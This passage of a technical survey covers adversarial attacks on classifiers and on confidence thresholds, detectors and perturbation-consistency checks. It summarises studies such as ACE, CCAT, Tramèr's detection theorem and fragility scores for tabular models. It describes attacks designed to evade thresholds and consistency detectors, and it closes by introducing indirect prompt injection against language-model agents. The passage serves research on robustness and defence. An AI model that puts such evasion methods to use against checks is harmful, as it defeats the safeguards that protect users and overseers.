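| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.007 | The attack succeeds despite the threshold |

The threshold more than triples the effort an attacker needs in every row, but it changes the outcome only in the second row. Ordinary image networks are usually like the third row, because a standard test gives the attacker many times the budget needed to change their answers.

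*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) reports an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95.08% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Its average confidence in its wrong answers under attack was 97.89%. This alone does not prove that a confidence threshold would fail. The network's average confidence in its correct clean answers rounded to 100.00%, so a developer could set the threshold at 99.5% and keep at least 99% of those answers. Some of the wrong answers under attack would probably fall below that threshold.

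But the attack in that experiment only had to change the answer. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) used attacks designed to get past the threshold as well. Standard attacks reduce the probability of the right class. With ten classes, this could leave the right class at 1% and each of the others at 11%, which a threshold would easily catch. Stutz and colleagues instead made the probability of a single wrong class as high as possible. They set the threshold for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network so that it kept 99% of correct clean predictions. With a budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the attacks got a wrong answer past the threshold for every test image.

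### Attacks on confidence alone

An attacker can also ruin the confidence ranking without changing any answers, which leaves accuracy the same. Galil and El-Yaniv's ACE attack lowers the model's confidence in its right answers and raises it in its wrong ones. For each image, ACE finds the direction in which confidence rises fastest and takes a small step along it if the model is wrong, or against it if the model is right. If the step would change the predicted class, ACE halves it and tries again, up to 15 times. If every step would change the class, ACE leaves the image unaltered.

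In the ten-prediction example, such an attack could raise the model's confidence in its two wrong answers above 99% and lower its confidence in the eight right ones below 80%. The model would still be 80% accurate on all ten inputs, but with the threshold at 80%, it would answer only two and get both wrong. The average selective risk would rise from 6.9% to 48.6%.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average selective risk of EfficientNetB0, which has 77.67% accuracy. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. In the second column, the attacker could see only the network's predicted labels and took the gradients from ten other networks.

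| Largest change to a pixel value | Attacker sees only labels | Attacker knows the network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 0.0005 | 7.9% | 29.2% |
| 0.005 | 18.5% | 55.3% |
| 0.05 | 30.1% | not tested |

The highest figure, 55.3%, is almost the worst possible. If a network with error rate e were more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one, its average selective risk would be about e(1 − ln e), which is 55.8% here. If a user accepted only the most confident 20% of answers, almost all of them would be wrong.

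The smallest changes are less of a threat in practice than in the table. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so saving the picture would erase it. A change of 0.005 is slightly more than one level and could survive.

Training SelectiveNet to decide what to reject, using a separate output, did not prevent the attack. On CIFAR-10, one version answered 77.8% of images with an error rate of 0.67%. Under ACE, the error rate at the same coverage was 8.29%. The network was wrong on 6.46% of all images, and 6.46/77.8 is 8.30%, so it now answered practically all of the images it got wrong. Averaging several networks made the attack less effective but did not stop it. Galil and El-Yaniv also tried an adversarially trained model and found no significant protection.

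To use ACE, an attacker has to know which of the model's answers are correct. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this limitation and suggest that an attacker could use another accurate model's answers instead. Some attackers may not need to know the correct answers. For example, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence whenever it approves a loan and lower it whenever it refuses one. The lender could monitor the model's accuracy and not detect the attack.

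The experiments also assume that the attacker can alter every input. A fraudster who controls only their own application can't lower the model's confidence on other applications, but to get past a fixed threshold they only need to raise its confidence in the wrong answer on their own.

### Robust models and overconfidence

If a model's confidence changes more slowly as the input changes, an attacker has more trouble getting a wrong answer past the threshold, so adversarial training should help. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compares 71 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same architectures. It defines overconfidence as the average confidence in wrong answers. The robust models were consistently less overconfident, even on clean images.

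A confidence threshold works only if wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. The table gives the AUROC for four of the CIFAR-10 networks. PGD uses the network's gradients, unlike Square Attack.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Robust | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
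| WideResNet-28-10 | Robust | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

The problem doesn't show up on clean images, where confidence separates right from wrong answers slightly better in the ordinary networks. Under PGD, confidence in the ordinary networks separates them worse than chance would. In the first of these networks, a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one about nine times in ten.

The robust networks do better under attack than on clean images, probably because PGD has barely enough budget to change their answers. The images it succeeds on end up just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low, and the answers it fails to change are mostly those that began with a large margin. A larger budget or an attack aimed at confidence would remove much of this advantage.

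Across all 71 pairs, the robust models were clearly better at identifying their own errors only under PGD. On clean images and under Square Attack, the two groups were about equally good at this. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust models are overfitted to the gradient-based attacks used to train them. They also report an average calibration error of 0.67 for the ordinary models on clean CIFAR-10 images. That can't be the usual average gap between confidence and accuracy, because most of these models are about 95% accurate and nearly always confident.

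Robust training does not always put the confidences in the right order. The comparison in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* that includes the ordinary network with 97.89% confidence also covers robust ones:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Confidence when right on clean images | Confidence when wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.08% | 100.00% | 97.89% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.11% | 56.58% | 75.00% |
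| TRADES | 81.49% | 53.94% | 50.46% |
| AWP | 82.61% | 88.83% | 37.98% |

The network trained with PGD was more confident when an attack had fooled it than when it correctly classified a clean image. A threshold low enough to keep most of its correct answers would therefore also let most successful attacks through. The network trained with AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights during training, was 51 points more confident when it correctly classified a clean image than when an attack had fooled it. These three robust networks have almost the same clean accuracy, so clean accuracy doesn't show which of them would work with a threshold.

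### Training for low confidence on altered images

Standard adversarial training trains a model to be confident in the right class everywhere within the perturbation budget. It sets no requirement beyond the budget, which Stutz and colleagues argue is why slightly larger or different perturbations succeed. Their method, CCAT, instead trains the model to become less confident as the image is changed further from the original, so that a confidence threshold can reject it.

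Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their normal labels. The other half consists of images altered to maximise confidence in a wrong class. For an altered image, the target is a mixture of the right label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight 1 − λ, where

λ = (1 − d/ε)¹⁰

and d is the L∞ size of the change. With ten classes, the target probability for the right class is 100% at d = 0, 41% at a tenth of the budget and just over 10% at half the budget. Ten per cent is no better than a guess. Stutz and colleagues expected the model to stay unsure beyond the budget as well, since it has no reason to become confident again there.

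CCAT also removes a conflict in standard adversarial training. Suppose a dataset contains only two distinct images, exactly ε apart and from different classes, with one making up 30% of the data and the other 70%. Standard adversarial training trains the model to be confident in both labels at both points, so the best the model can do is always give the more common label, with 30% error. CCAT trains it to give equal probabilities at distance ε, so it can still classify both images correctly. Such conflicts must be rare on CIFAR-10, where Yang and colleagues found that images from different classes are much farther apart than the usual perturbation budget.

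To evaluate CCAT, Stutz and colleagues set the threshold on 1,000 held-out clean images so that it kept 99% of the correct predictions. On SVHN, the set of photographed house numbers, this put the threshold at a confidence of about 0.6. They then calculated a robust error after rejection:

- The numerator counts the images for which some permitted change gives a wrong answer that passes the threshold.
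- The denominator counts the images for which at least one permitted version, altered or not, passes the threshold.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 images fail the threshold in every permitted version, and another 30 have a version that passes with a wrong answer. The robust error is 30/80, or 37.5%. Forcing the model to reject an image it would have classified correctly does not count as an error. The measure therefore overstates reliability when an attacker wants to overwhelm the people who handle rejected inputs.

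The table shows the error after rejection, in per cent. All adversarial training used L∞ changes of up to 0.03, so the last three columns cover attacks the models were not trained on.

| Dataset and training | Clean | L∞ 0.03 | L∞ 0.06 | L2 2 | L0 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 2.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.7 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 2.5 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 | 73.6 |
| SVHN, CCAT | 2.1 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
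| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 7.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 15.5 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 6.7 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 23.0 |

The ordinary networks have low clean error after rejection, but the confidence threshold hardly protects them from manipulated images. CCAT is as accurate as they are on clean images and does much better than standard adversarial training against the L2 and L0 attacks. Against the L∞ attack used in training, CCAT does better than standard adversarial training on SVHN and somewhat worse on CIFAR-10. When the L∞ budget doubles on CIFAR-10, CCAT fails on more than nine images in ten, so its low confidence on manipulated images does not extend as far as Stutz and colleagues had hoped. A larger network trained with TRADES had a CIFAR-10 error of only 43.5% at an L∞ budget of 0.03, but its clean error was 13.2%.

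CCAT's true error may be higher than these figures. On SVHN, the best single attack run got wrong answers past the threshold for 23.6% of images, while all 84 runs together did so for 39.1%. For standard adversarial training, the figures were closer, at 52.1% and 56.0%. CCAT's larger gap suggests that different runs succeed on different images, so further runs would probably succeed on more.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

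Rejecting an altered image looks easier than classifying it correctly, since the model only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. In his terms, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image at distance ε if it classifies the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within ε. Anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that never rejects and is equally robust at distance ε/2:

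1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives an answer, return that answer.
2. If it rejects the input, search all the points within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and return its answer for that point.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The detector accepts the clean original, which is within ε/2 of the altered image, so the search always finds a point. Any point it finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, and therefore within ε of the original. The detector never accepts a misclassified point within that distance, so the classifier's answer at the point found is right.

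Error-correcting codes can also detect more errors than they can correct. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

Step 2 is far too slow for real images, so the classifier is not practical, but Tramèr uses it to test whether claims about detectors are plausible. For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a CIFAR-10 detector with 5% ordinary error that missed at most 19% of attacks and rejected at most 20% of clean images, at an L2 distance of 4. These rates add up to at most 44%, so the detector should be robust on at least 56% of images. By the theorem, someone could then build a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier achieved 10%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known.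 Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade their detectors, and other researchers later broke many of these detectors.

A confidence threshold is also a detector, so the same check applies to CCAT. On CIFAR-10, its 68.4% error at an L∞ distance of 0.03 implies a classifier with at most about 32% robust accuracy at 0.015. Tramèr reports 79% for the best known classifier at almost the same distance, so the CCAT result is plausible. The L2 result is closer to the limit. Its 52.2% error at a distance of 2 implies up to 48% robust accuracy at a distance of 1, while the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 66% at 0.85 and 36% at 1.35.

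The theorem still allows rejection to double the distance at which a model is robust. Results with mathematical guarantees suggest this gain is real. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier was robust on 39% of images at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector that was fast enough to use was robust on 37% at 8/255.

The theorem's relevance to practical detectors depends on whether unlimited computing time would make classifiers more robust. If it would, an efficient detector could exist without a comparable efficient classifier, and a strong claim about a detector would be less suspicious. Tramèr thinks unlimited computing time is unlikely to help, because robust classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of data rather than computing time, but he does not claim to have settled the matter. The proof also needs a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more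 than ε. The usual measure of the size of an adversarial patch does not have this property, so the theorem does not cover patches.

Tramèr's definition also counts the rejection of a clean image as an error, which hides one benefit of passing rejected inputs to a person. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, a sturdy feature is right 95% of the time, and the average of many weak features is almost always right until an attacker reverses it. A model that answers only when the two agree would reject 5% of clean inputs and get nearly all the others right. An attacker could make it give a wrong answer only on the 5% of inputs whose sturdy feature is wrong. A classifier that used the sturdy feature alone would also fail on 5% of inputs. Tramèr's measure rates the two about equally, even though the classifier gives wrong answers to clean inputs that the other model would refer to a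 person.

### Tests from 2026

Developers still build detectors that combine confidence with other signals. In *AEGIS*, Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) compare a network's predictions on randomly altered copies of an image and estimate how uncertain the final judgement is. Their system had an AUROC of 92.1% on small ImageNet pictures, some clean and some altered by one of five types of attack. It had been trained to recognise those five types, so the score does not measure how well it would detect an attack designed to evade it. Boughdiri and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can keep a model's confidence high while changing its answer.

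Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that could reject inputs. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, then looked for the largest share of inputs (the coverage) that the networks could answer with no more than 5% of the answers wrong. For three recent training methods, that coverage was 26%, 23% and 18%.

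The first of these methods had 52.4% robust accuracy, so it got 476 out of 1,000 attacked images wrong. At 26% coverage, it answered 260 and got 13 wrong. The threshold rejected 97% of the wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones.

For standard adversarial training, uncertainty separated right from wrong answers better under attack (AUROC 97.5%) than on clean images (86.8%). Sournac and colleagues' conclusion that uncertainty no longer separates them under attack therefore does not hold for every method. Coverage is low largely because about half the answers are wrong to begin with, and a 5% error limit allows very few of them.

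They also propose a new training method, EV-AT, and judge it mainly by the share of all inputs that a model answers wrongly, averaged over every level of coverage. Under attack this was 10.70% for EV-AT and 12.32% for standard adversarial training. For a model with error rate e, the measure equals

e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC).

The first term would remain even if the ranking were perfect. It is 9.95% for EV-AT and 11.70% for standard adversarial training, which accounts for the whole difference. EV-AT does better in this comparison because it makes fewer errors under attack. Its confidence is slightly worse at identifying those errors, with an AUROC that works out at about 97.0%, compared with 97.5% for standard adversarial training.

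AutoAttack is designed to change the model's answer, whether or not the model is confident in the new one. An attacker who also aimed to pass the confidence threshold could make these models answer more inputs wrongly, so the coverage at which 95% of answers are right may be even lower.

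## Whether confidence and perturbation checks add to each other

A model's confidence comes from a single run on a single input. A developer can also alter the input slightly, run the model again and check whether the answer stays the same. A stable answer looks safer than one that changes, but the extra runs are useful only if they reveal something that the confidence did not. Two studies from autumn 2026 seem to disagree about whether they do. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports that such checks add almost nothing on ordinary images. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) reports that they reveal a great deal about confident predictions from tabular data.

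### A consistency score for images

Kalita and Singh altered each test image in six mild ways. They rotated it by 2°, raised its brightness by 10%, raised its contrast by 10%, added faint noise, blurred it slightly and compressed it as a JPEG. From the model's answers to the six copies they calculated three numbers:

- Label stability is the share of copies that keep the original label.
- Confidence deviation is the average change in the model's confidence, whether up or down.
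- The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the confidence deviation.

Suppose a model labels an image "cat" with 88% confidence. Five of the six copies keep that label, and the confidence changes by 6 percentage points on average. Label stability is 0.83, confidence deviation is 0.06, and the consistency score is (0.83 + 0.94)/2 = 0.89. Confidence deviation compares the highest probabilities regardless of class, so a copy labeled "fox" with 88% confidence would add nothing to it, even though the label has changed.

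### What a flip requires

For a label to flip, some rival class has to overtake the original one. Let γ be the logit margin on the clean image, and let Δ be the logit displacement, which lists how much the alteration changes each class's logit. A rival that overtakes the original class must gain at least γ on it:

Δ(rival) − Δ(original) ≥ γ.

For any two numbers u and v, 2(u² + v²) exceeds (u − v)² by exactly (u + v)², which is never negative. The left side is therefore at most √2 times √(Δ(rival)² + Δ(original)²). That square root uses only two entries of Δ, so it can't be larger than the length of the whole displacement, ‖Δ‖. A flip therefore requires

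γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

The earlier image with logits of 5, 3 and 0 has a margin of 2, so an alteration can flip the prediction only if it moves the logits by a distance of at least 1.41. Lowering "cat" by 1 and raising "fox" by 1 moves them exactly that far and produces a tie at 4.

Whether an answer flips depends on its margin, which the clean output already contains, and on how the logits move. A consistency check can therefore add information about errors only if the logits of wrongly classified images move differently from those of correctly classified images with the same clean output. To test this, Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by margin and compared them only within each group. The size of the logit displacement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. Label stability, which also reflects its direction, reached only 0.535.

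### Ordinary images

As expected, the consistency score was a poor substitute for confidence on clean images. The table gives the AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones. "Frozen" networks keep their ImageNet weights except in the last layer, which is trained on the new images.

| Networks | Confidence | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
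| Frozen transformers | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| CIFAR-10 networks trained end to end | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

For the frozen convolutional networks, the deficit is 0.057, with a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.073. Consistency did worse in all 16 combinations of network and dataset, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. It was least useful for predictions with at least 90% confidence, where a second check would help most. For those predictions, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the logit margin.

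Extra runs can help. For the networks trained end to end, averaging predictions over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of the input gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence. Averaging can improve the confidence estimate, whereas counting disagreements mostly measures the margin again with more noise.

Results from language models fit the same explanation. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), six models answered questions in French before and after small changes to the text, and most of the right answers that became wrong had small margins beforehand. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions about medical images. When the researchers added a "none of the above" option, the answers that flipped were already more uncertain before the change, for every model and every measure of uncertainty.

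Consistency was no better for comparing whole models. Kalita and Singh trained the last layers of 13 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted images. Clean accuracy predicted the networks' ranking on the corrupted images almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. After controlling for clean accuracy, the correlation between average consistency and accuracy on the corrupted images was only 0.08. Consistency did seem to predict which networks would do better under corruption than their clean accuracy suggested, but that correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.19 without one badly calibrated network.

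### Noise and attacks

The argument for redundancy assumes that the clean output is informative. The argument can fail when something in the input has inflated the model's confidence, because altering the image may partly reverse that effect.

Noise is one such case. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin's. Blurring was the most useful alteration, with an AUROC of 0.878 on its own against 0.753 for the margin. Blur removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably came from the noise. But a developer has to know what kind of corruption to expect. When Kalita and Singh trained a combination of confidence and consistency on every family of corruption except noise, including consistency raised the AUROC on noise by only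 0.002. Over all 19 kinds of corruption, consistency was slightly worse than confidence.

Attacks inflate confidence by design. Kalita and Singh predicted that consistency would distinguish attacked images from clean ones better than confidence would, then attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. The table gives the AUROC for that task. Feature drift is how far the network's last internal representation moves under the same six alterations.

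| L∞ budget | Confidence | Consistency score | Feature drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.829 | 0.914 |
| 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.800 | 0.936 |
| 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.726 | 0.888 |

The prediction was right in every run, but the comparison overstates the advantage of consistency at the larger budgets. An AUROC of 0.023 at 8/255 means that attacked images nearly always have higher confidence than clean ones. A detector that flagged unusually confident answers would therefore score 0.977 at 8/255 and 0.895 at 4/255, better than consistency at both. At 2/255 it would score only 0.63, and consistency does better. An attacker could also evade this detector by stopping the attack once the wrong answer had ordinary confidence.

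None of these attacks tried to evade the consistency check. Kalita and Singh also ran an adaptive attack on four of the networks, which tries to make the model wrong while keeping its prediction stable under the six alterations. A weight sets how much the attack values stability. At a budget of 4/255 the results were:

| Weight on stability | Attacks that change the answer | AUROC of consistency for detection |
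|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 |

With a weight of 5, attacked images became more stable than clean ones and detection fell far below chance, but only 6% of attacks still worked. Kalita and Singh conclude that this attacker can rarely fool the model and keep the image stable at the same time.

The 6% is probably due in large part to how the attack works. It rewards stability of whatever the model currently predicts, which at the start is usually the right answer. When stability is weighted heavily, the attack therefore mostly makes the right answer more secure. An attacker who changed the answer first and stabilised it afterwards might do much better. Kalita and Singh didn't test stronger attacks like this, and they don't claim robustness.

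The attack with a weight of 1 is more worrying than the one with a weight of 5 because it weakens detection while keeping a 70% success rate. But its successes were less stable than its failures. Among the attacked images, consistency ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.23 for confidence.

### A certificate that needs only the margin

The flip inequality also gives a cheap way to certify that an answer will survive the six alterations without running them on each new image. To limit failures to 5%, a developer would:

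1. Run the six alterations on 1,000 unlabelled images like those the model will receive, and record √2 times the largest displacement for each image.
2. Take the 951st smallest of these values as the threshold.
3. Certify a new image if its logit margin is above the threshold.

If an alteration flips the classification of a certified image, the inequality implies that the image's value is at least as large as its margin, and so above the threshold. If the images all come from the same distribution, the new image's value is equally likely to hold any rank among all 1,001. The chance that it exceeds the threshold, which is the 951st smallest of the other 1,000 values, is therefore at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%.

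In 84 runs with frozen networks, the share of images that were both certified and flipped never exceeded 0.3%. But the certificate covered only 23.2% of images on average, ranging from 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, to 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The guarantee limits the share of all images that are certified and then flip, so it is uninformative for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where that share couldn't reach 5% even if every certified image flipped.

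Certified answers were right 98.9% of the time, and uncertified answers 82.6%. This gap is expected because the certificate is a threshold on the logit margin, so it selects confident predictions. The certificate covers six mild alterations, none designed to cause harm, and offers no protection against an attacker. It also depends on new images resembling the calibration images, and it certified fewer than 1% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

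If an attack changes the model's answer, moving from the attacked image back to the original changes it again, so the flip inequality also limits the attacked image's margin. If the logits can move by at most L per unit of distance, any successful attack within a budget ε leaves a margin of at most √2·Lε, and a detector that rejects every margin at or below that bound will catch it.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, built detectors on this principle. L is usually enormous or unknown, so they estimated it near each input. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and an L2 budget of 0.5, one of their detectors rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training reduced this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks, but rejecting nearly a third of clean inputs would be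 too much for most purposes.

### How many fields hold up a prediction

Cenacchi and colleagues studied a different kind of change, the loss of an input field. Tabular models often receive records in which a field is missing, out of date or unreliable, and a prediction may depend heavily on that field. The researchers simulated the loss by replacing the field's value with a neutral one, usually the average in the training data. They changed all columns derived from the same original field as a group.

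Their greedy flip budget is the number of groups they had to replace before the prediction changed:

1. Replace each group on its own and record how much the logit margin falls.
2. Rank the groups from the largest fall to the smallest.
3. Replace them one after another in that order until the prediction changes.

Suppose a model predicts that two loan applicants will repay, each with a margin of 3.0, which corresponds to 95% confidence. The table shows the margin in favor of "will repay" as fields are lost.

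| Fields replaced | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| The most important | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| The two most important | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| The three most important | −0.6 | −1.1 |

A's flip budget is 3 and B's is 1. Their confidence is identical, so no confidence threshold could tell them apart.

The procedure can miss a smaller set of fields that would flip the prediction. For example, savings and property value may substitute for each other, so that losing either one changes little but losing both flips the prediction. Both would then rank low in step 2. Cenacchi and colleagues checked 2,048 cases by trying every combination. The greedy budget was right in 86.9% of them and too high in 9.2%. It can't be too low, because it comes from a set of fields that does flip the prediction, so the figures leave 3.9% of cases unaccounted for.

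They ranked predictions by a fragility score that combines the flip budget, how quickly the margin falls as groups are lost, and the smallest partial degradation that changes the answer. They tested the score on seven public datasets, including census, bank and credit records, with nine kinds of model from logistic regression to neural networks. They counted a prediction as fragile if it had at least 90% confidence and random masking, dropout or noise either changed the answer or removed at least half of its margin.

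The score identified fragile predictions with an AUROC of 0.915. Reviewing the 20% of confident predictions with the highest scores would catch 88.9% of the fragile ones, according to the paper's text (its table gives 91.4%). Selecting the same share by confidence or by energy, a score that combines all the logits, would catch 31.8% to 37.4%, and selecting it at random would catch 20%.

Reversing the confidence ranking would reduce the fragility score's lead in AUROC from the reported 0.405 to about 0.35. Confidence scored 0.434, which is below chance, so the reversed ranking would score about 0.57. That is better than the 0.510 for energy, which Cenacchi and colleagues treat as the best simple alternative. But a user would have to know which direction to choose, and the better direction differed between datasets. Confidence scored 0.321 on credit-card defaults and 0.669 on electricity prices.

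Good performance on clean data was no better a guide. LightGBM and Extra Trees, which both combine many decision trees, each had an AUROC of 0.998 on clean records from Covertype, a forest cover dataset. As fields were lost, LightGBM's margin fell by an average of 18% along the path and Extra Trees' margin fell by 70%.

### Wrong predictions and fragile predictions

Kalita and Singh tested whether consistency predicts if an answer is wrong, while Cenacchi and colleagues tested whether their score predicts if an answer would change. An answer can be right even though it depends on a single field, like applicant B's if B repays. It can also be wrong and very hard to change.

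Kalita and Singh found many answers of the latter kind in a set of retinal scans. One network was right on 62.9% of the scans but kept its label for an average of 91.3% of the altered copies. The rotation had no effect on these small images, so the figure for the other five alterations is about 90%. Part of the reason was that some diseases were rare in the training data. Drusen, deposits under the retina, appeared in 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. The network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers were as stable as its other answers. Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect by removing 98% of the birds and cats from the CIFAR-10 training set. The new network recognised 9% of birds and cats but kept its label for 82% of their altered copies.

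Fragility and error are still related. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) reports that predictions that stay the same under larger changes to the model itself tend to be right more often. But an input close to a decision boundary can be on the right or wrong side of it. A fragility score therefore cannot show whether a particular prediction is wrong, as Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*.

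Their own results also show that confidence is sometimes excellent at finding fragile predictions. They measured the distance to the decision boundary for 10,000 test images in each of 32 adversarially trained networks, then used only the logit margin to try to identify the images within 8/255 of the boundary. The AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 for 30 of the networks, and 0.67 and 0.83 for the other two. The flat-boundary formula suggests why. If the margin can fall at a similar rate for every image, ranking images by margin is the same as ranking them by distance. Confidence fails on the loan applicants because their margins are the same but can fall at very different rates.

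Cenacchi and colleagues define fragility in a way that makes confidence even less useful for predicting it. A prediction with a margin of 8 has 99.97% confidence. If noise halves the margin to 4, the model is still 98% confident in the same answer, but the prediction counts as fragile. The definition depends on the share of the margin lost, so a large margin doesn't automatically protect a prediction from counting as fragile, whereas it would if only a changed answer counted.

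### Whether the fragility score predicts itself

Cenacchi and colleagues degraded inputs both to calculate their score and to decide which predictions were fragile. If both steps had used the same changes, a high AUROC would have been guaranteed and would have meant very little.

They took several precautions against this. The score comes from replacing groups in a fixed order and by fixed amounts, while the labels come from random masking, dropout and noise, which the score does not use. They set the thresholds of 90% confidence and half the margin in advance and used them for every dataset and model. A simpler score, the largest fall in margin from replacing a single group, had an AUROC of only 0.662, so degrading the inputs in some way is evidently not enough to produce a result like 0.915.

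These precautions rule out direct copying, but they don't make the score and the labels independent. A model that relies on one field will do badly both when that field is replaced and when it is masked at random. The experiment shows that sensitivity to one kind of data loss predicts sensitivity to similar kinds. This is useful, but it doesn't establish that the score can predict failures in practice.

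In a further test, closer to real conditions, Cenacchi and colleagues replaced random masking with the patterns of missing, unknown and unavailable fields already in the datasets. The score's AUROC fell to 0.827, compared with 0.696 for the best alternative. On three of the datasets, the figures were 0.812 and 0.682. The researchers still filled the missing fields by the same replacement rule that the score uses, so some of the overlap remained. They acknowledge that only records of actual data failures could show whether the score works in deployment.

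### Searching for confident errors

Perturbation can help find wrong answers if it is compared with confidence instead of replacing it. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) wanted to help someone such as a doctor check a classifier without labelling thousands of images. They used an attack that uses only the model's decisions to estimate how much each image had to change before the classifier's answer changed, then fitted a curve for the typical change at each level of confidence. An image's adversarial distance is its own change minus the typical change at its confidence level, so a strongly negative value means the answer is much easier to overturn than its confidence suggests. A person then labels the images with the lowest values first.

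A search of this kind should find more errors than the confidence implies. Among 20 predictions with 90% confidence, one would expect two errors, so eight would be four times the expected rate. Bennette and colleagues tested a classifier of cats and dogs and found errors at about four times the expected rate after 20 images, and still at more than twice that rate after 50. Random sampling, selection of the least confident predictions, and two earlier search methods all found errors at about the expected rate.

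The researchers had removed black cats from the training images, and in many of its errors the classifier called a pale dog a cat. It had apparently learned to treat a light color as a sign of a cat. Other features, such as a dark nose, still pointed to a dog, which may be why a small change was enough to correct the answer.

This seems to conflict with Kalita and Singh's finding that, at a given margin, the size of the displacement barely predicts errors. But Bennette and colleagues measured the smallest change that would flip each answer, not the response to a fixed set of mild alterations. They had also biased the classifier in a way that made its confidence misleading, much as noise does. And they looked only at the 20 to 50 most extreme images out of 2,000, where a high error rate would hardly affect an AUROC calculated over all of them. The decline from four times the expected rate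 to a little over twice suggests that the signal is concentrated in a few images.

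## Language models and agents under manipulated inputs

A language model's clean accuracy is usually its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of exam questions, coding problems or office tasks with known answers. Agents are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and their score is the share of tasks they complete. An agent collects much of its input itself, from files, emails and web pages that other people wrote, so an attacker can manipulate it without changing the user's request.

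### What replaces distance

Distance is a poor guide to how much a change to a text matters, so researchers limit the kind of change instead:

- Meaning-preserving edits put the same question in other words, reorder its answer options or introduce spelling mistakes.
- Corrupted context leaves out, adds or falsifies information that comes with a task, but the task can still be completed.
- Planted instructions in documents and web pages are what researchers call indirect prompt injection.

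A person or another model has to judge whether the right answer has stayed the same after a text input is changed. Robust accuracy on text measures performance only on the changes that someone thought to test.

Measured reliability also depends on how the tester combines results across different wordings of the same question. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in each of five wordings. Its average accuracy is 90%, but the share of questions it answers correctly in all five wordings is 90% if it fails on the same questions every time and only 50% if it fails on different questions each time. An attacker who can choose the wording would therefore succeed on 10% of questions in the first case and 50% in the second.

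In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier tests of this kind that small changes to a prompt can substantially alter a model's answers.

### Missing, irrelevant and false information

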